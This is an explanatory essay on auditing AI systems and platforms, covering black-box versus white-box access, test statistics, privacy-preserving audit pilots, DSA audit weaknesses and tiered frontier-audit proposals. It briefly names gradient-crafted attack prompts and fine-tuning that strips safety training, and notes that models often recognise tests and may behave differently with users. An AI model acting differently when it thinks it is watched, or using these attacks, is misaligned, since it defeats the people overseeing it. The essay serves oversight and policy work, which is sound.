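Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot would help someone plan a cyberattack. With black-box access, she can only write prompts and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is too limited, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. The tester also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter.

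White-box access gives an evaluator better ways to search for harmful behavior. She can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person would be very unlikely to think of them. She can also fine-tune the model on a few harmful examples, which can undo most of its safety training. This shows what someone who stole the model's weights could get it to do.

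White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues consider a chatbot that might tell conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. A black-box tester can only compare its answers, while a white-box tester can train a simple program to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the program fails, the model is less likely to be tailoring its answers. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the program may have missed something and these methods are still imperfect.

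Even with the weights, an auditor can't tell what a company knew before release or why it made certain choices. That requires what the paper calls "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, source code and internal test results. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets, for example, found hateful content and material related to child abuse that others had overlooked.

| Access | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
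|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How does the product respond to these prompts, and how often does it fail? | Which failures did the tester not think to look for? |
| White-box | Can a targeted attack or fine-tuning bring out a hidden ability? What information does the model use internally? | What did the company know, and how do people use the product? |
| Internal documents and data | What did the model learn from? What did the company's tests find, and how did it respond? | Does the finished product behave as the documents describe? |

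*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box testing the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence of how the system behaves. It is also easy to repeat and carries less risk than deeper access. Google went further in its 2021 lobbying on the AI Act, claiming that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. These points are good reasons to include black-box tests, but not to rely on them alone. Auditors who test only the app could miss what the model does without the app's filter, and those who study only the weights could miss a fault in the filter.

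Even deep access to one model may not be enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company. A developer may have dozens of versions, including some for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The AI Office can demand a model's weights, but it has to know which models to ask about.

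### How much does a clean test prove?

Suppose a tester draws n conversations at random from real use and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A chatbot that passed all of them could still fail in 10,000 out of 10 million conversations. The true number may be much lower, but 3,000 tests are too few to establish that. The tester would need 3 million clean tests to lower the bound to one in a million.

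Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 conversations, 3,000 random tests have about a 74% chance of finding nothing. A low average failure rate also offers little protection against attackers, who choose prompts likely to cause failures. For severe harms, a tester therefore needs to search for the worst case as well as estimate the average failure rate.

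The calculation only works if the tests are independent. A tester who writes 100 questions and rewords each one 30 times has 3,000 prompts. But if the chatbot treats all versions of a question alike, she learns little more than she would from the original 100. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3%, or 300,000 failures in 10 million conversations.

The tests must also resemble real use. Single questions in English reveal little about how a chatbot responds to a Slovak teenager who talks to it for three hours. Tests through an API can miss the instructions, filters and search tools in the public app. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Recent models also often identify a conversation as a likely test, so they may behave differently with ordinary users.

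### Studying data without seeing it

A sample of real conversations would solve some of these problems, but it might contain users' medical histories. OpenMined, a non-profit, has built software that lets researchers ask questions about data they cannot see. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two pilots.

The first, in 2023, was part of the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online, and involved the French video platform Dailymotion. Dailymotion loaded a secure server with data on how strongly its algorithm recommended each video, and gave the researchers mock data to write and test their code with. The researchers proposed to study whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and the code, then let the code run on the real data. The researchers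 received the result without seeing the data, and found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote such videos.

In the second pilot, the UK AI Security Institute wanted to keep its biology questions secret from Anthropic, because test questions about weapons could be dangerous or help a developer prepare. Anthropic wanted to protect its model's weights from the institute. They used a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that ran the questions on the model without revealing either the questions or the weights. The enclave also produced certificates proving that it had run only code both sides had approved. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

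This trial tested the method on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, rather than on a frontier model. Both the model and the biology questions were already public. Beers and Toner say that the main research problems are solved, but that applying the method to the largest models will need significant engineering work.

Both pilots also required the owner's approval for every question, so a company could block research that might embarrass it. Dailymotion's researchers also depended on the company to upload complete data. Future versions could check that an owner has not deleted records or swapped the model. But software cannot give researchers a legal right to an answer, so Beers and Toner want legislation for research that companies would rather refuse. The DSA's procedure for vetted researchers could provide that right for research on platforms, if coordinators ordered companies to run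 researchers' code on data the researchers cannot see.

Simpler ways to give people access to secrets already exist. Auditors can work at a company's offices, use its computers and sign confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts. They also argue that a developer's employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit, may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to them.

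### What platform audits show about independence

Article 37 of the DSA requires each designated service to hire and pay an independent auditor every year. The auditor gives a positive, positive-with-comments or negative opinion on the company's compliance, and recommends improvements if the opinion isn't fully positive. Zornetta (2026) describes these audits as one of the Act's most significant innovations, because they address the long-standing problem that nobody could verify what platforms disclosed.

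Three of the largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), published in late 2024. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found the audits unambitious. EY agreed with Meta that it would not interpret the law, so it checked Facebook against the wording of the DSA and, where available, Meta's own definitions. Its report describes checking that Facebook had sent a confirmation for a complaint, but does not mention large-scale tests.

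Auditors mostly examined how the companies had assessed their risks, not whether they had reached the right conclusions. With AI features, a company can follow the procedure and still overlook its own chatbot. For example, X's 2026 report acknowledges that AI features make it easier to produce fake intimate images. But according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), it mostly treats this as a risk from content made elsewhere. An auditor who checked only the procedure could accept that assessment without testing Grok, X's own chatbot, which is where a test of the platform would start.

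In the second round of audits, in 2025, positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). But 19 of the 23 services still received a negative overall opinion. Companies most often failed to tell people promptly what had happened to their complaints and how to appeal.

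KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, and its percentages leave out the many duties on which auditors gave no opinion. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties because the Commission was already investigating them. An auditors' industry group recommends this approach, arguing that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Holznagel points out that Article 37 contains no such exception. An auditor could instead give an opinion based on the available evidence and explain its limits.

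In practice, audits have lacked an independent opinion where one would be most useful. Because of an investigation, KPMG gave no opinion in the first round on how AliExpress assessed and reduced its risks. The Commission later fined AliExpress for failing at both. Temu, the other marketplace it fined, had not published an audit report by December 2025.

FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, did give opinions on duties under investigation, and some were negative. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender, moderation, advertising and use of data affected its risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but did not provide the document. X then refused to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group.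 BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

X may have had other reasons for the change, and some EU rules require companies to rotate auditors. But the DSA let X dismiss a critical auditor after one report, which could discourage the next one from being equally frank. Pornhub kept its critical auditor, FTI, but did not follow its advice. According to Scott and Jahangir, FTI found the site non-compliant on protecting minors in 2026 for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of all visitors, arguing that this would create privacy risks and push people to less safe sites.

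### Skill, time and freedom to publish

An accounting firm can check whether a manager signed a form but may lack the skills to judge a recommender system. The DSA requires auditors to have technical competence, yet Holznagel found that EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no opinion on how the platforms' algorithms were designed or operated. AI evaluators know how to test models, but Brundage and colleagues found that they seldom examined how companies make safety decisions. A lead auditor could combine these skills by hiring specialists.

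The field also lacks settled methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, has published best practices for outside evaluators. But Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers the science too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe. Evaluators can report what they found under specific test conditions, but should not promise that nothing else is wrong.

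Preparation can take up much of an evaluator's time. Developers may spend weeks or months finding the right settings for fine-tuning, according to Casper and colleagues, so an outsider starting from scratch could use up the Code's usual 20 business days before getting any results. Access to the company's code and engineers would help. UK AISI reports that France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to first work out which decision their results should inform.

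A change to the model or its filters can make an audit's conclusions out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions change. Auditors would review the company's management once or twice a year, examine major releases as they happen, and monitor the product in between with automated tests.

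Finally, readers need enough information to judge the check. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends publishing as much as possible, so that others can see the limits of an evaluation and repeat it where feasible, with exceptions for some details, such as test questions about biological weapons. The number of tests, the type of access and the source of funding are rarely dangerous to reveal. Albert notes that although the DSA audits are public, researchers struggled to work out what methods and evidence the auditors had used.

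### Proposals for auditing frontier AI developers

AI developers face less outside checking than makers of many household products. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI who founded the auditing institute AVERI, told Fortune (2026) that independent laboratories test even the batteries in vacuum cleaners. A paper by Brundage and colleagues proposes four levels of assurance so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

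| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the audit could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on and off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in the paperwork | Deliberate concealment; gaps between paperwork and practice |
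| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some internal workings, test records and staff interviews | Careless practices; test results the company selected because they looked good | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, plus training data and internal decisions | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
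| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

The paper recommends level 1 audits for all frontier AI and, soon, level 2 audits for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. Level 3 is currently very difficult, and level 4 is not yet feasible. Illinois's compulsory audits, which begin in 2028, have no comparable levels, so readers will have to work out from each report how deeply the auditor looked.

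Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI or could sell audits, so they would benefit from more demand for audits. Their cost estimates still suggest that money is not the main obstacle for large developers. Qualified auditors are harder to find, and some of the best candidates own shares in AI companies. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and requiring specialists on the team to disclose theirs.

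The companies are more cautious about outside checks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, says third-party assessments can confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate". That wording would leave companies free to decide when they need an assessment. Brundage and colleagues instead want a public body to set standards for auditors and punish poor work, as the United States does for financial auditors. That body would need to check the quality of the tests as well as the paperwork, or AI audits could repeat the weaknesses of the first DSA audits.

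The hardest problem is how to pay auditors without making them dependent on the company. Financial rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees, but AI auditors may struggle to stay below such a limit because there are so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues would require outside funding from level 3 upwards. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. This would make auditors less dependent on any one company, but the industry would still control the money if an industry group ran the fund. An independent body could instead distribute the money and appoint each auditor for a fixed term. Under such a system, X could have disputed FTI's findings but could not have replaced FTI the following year.
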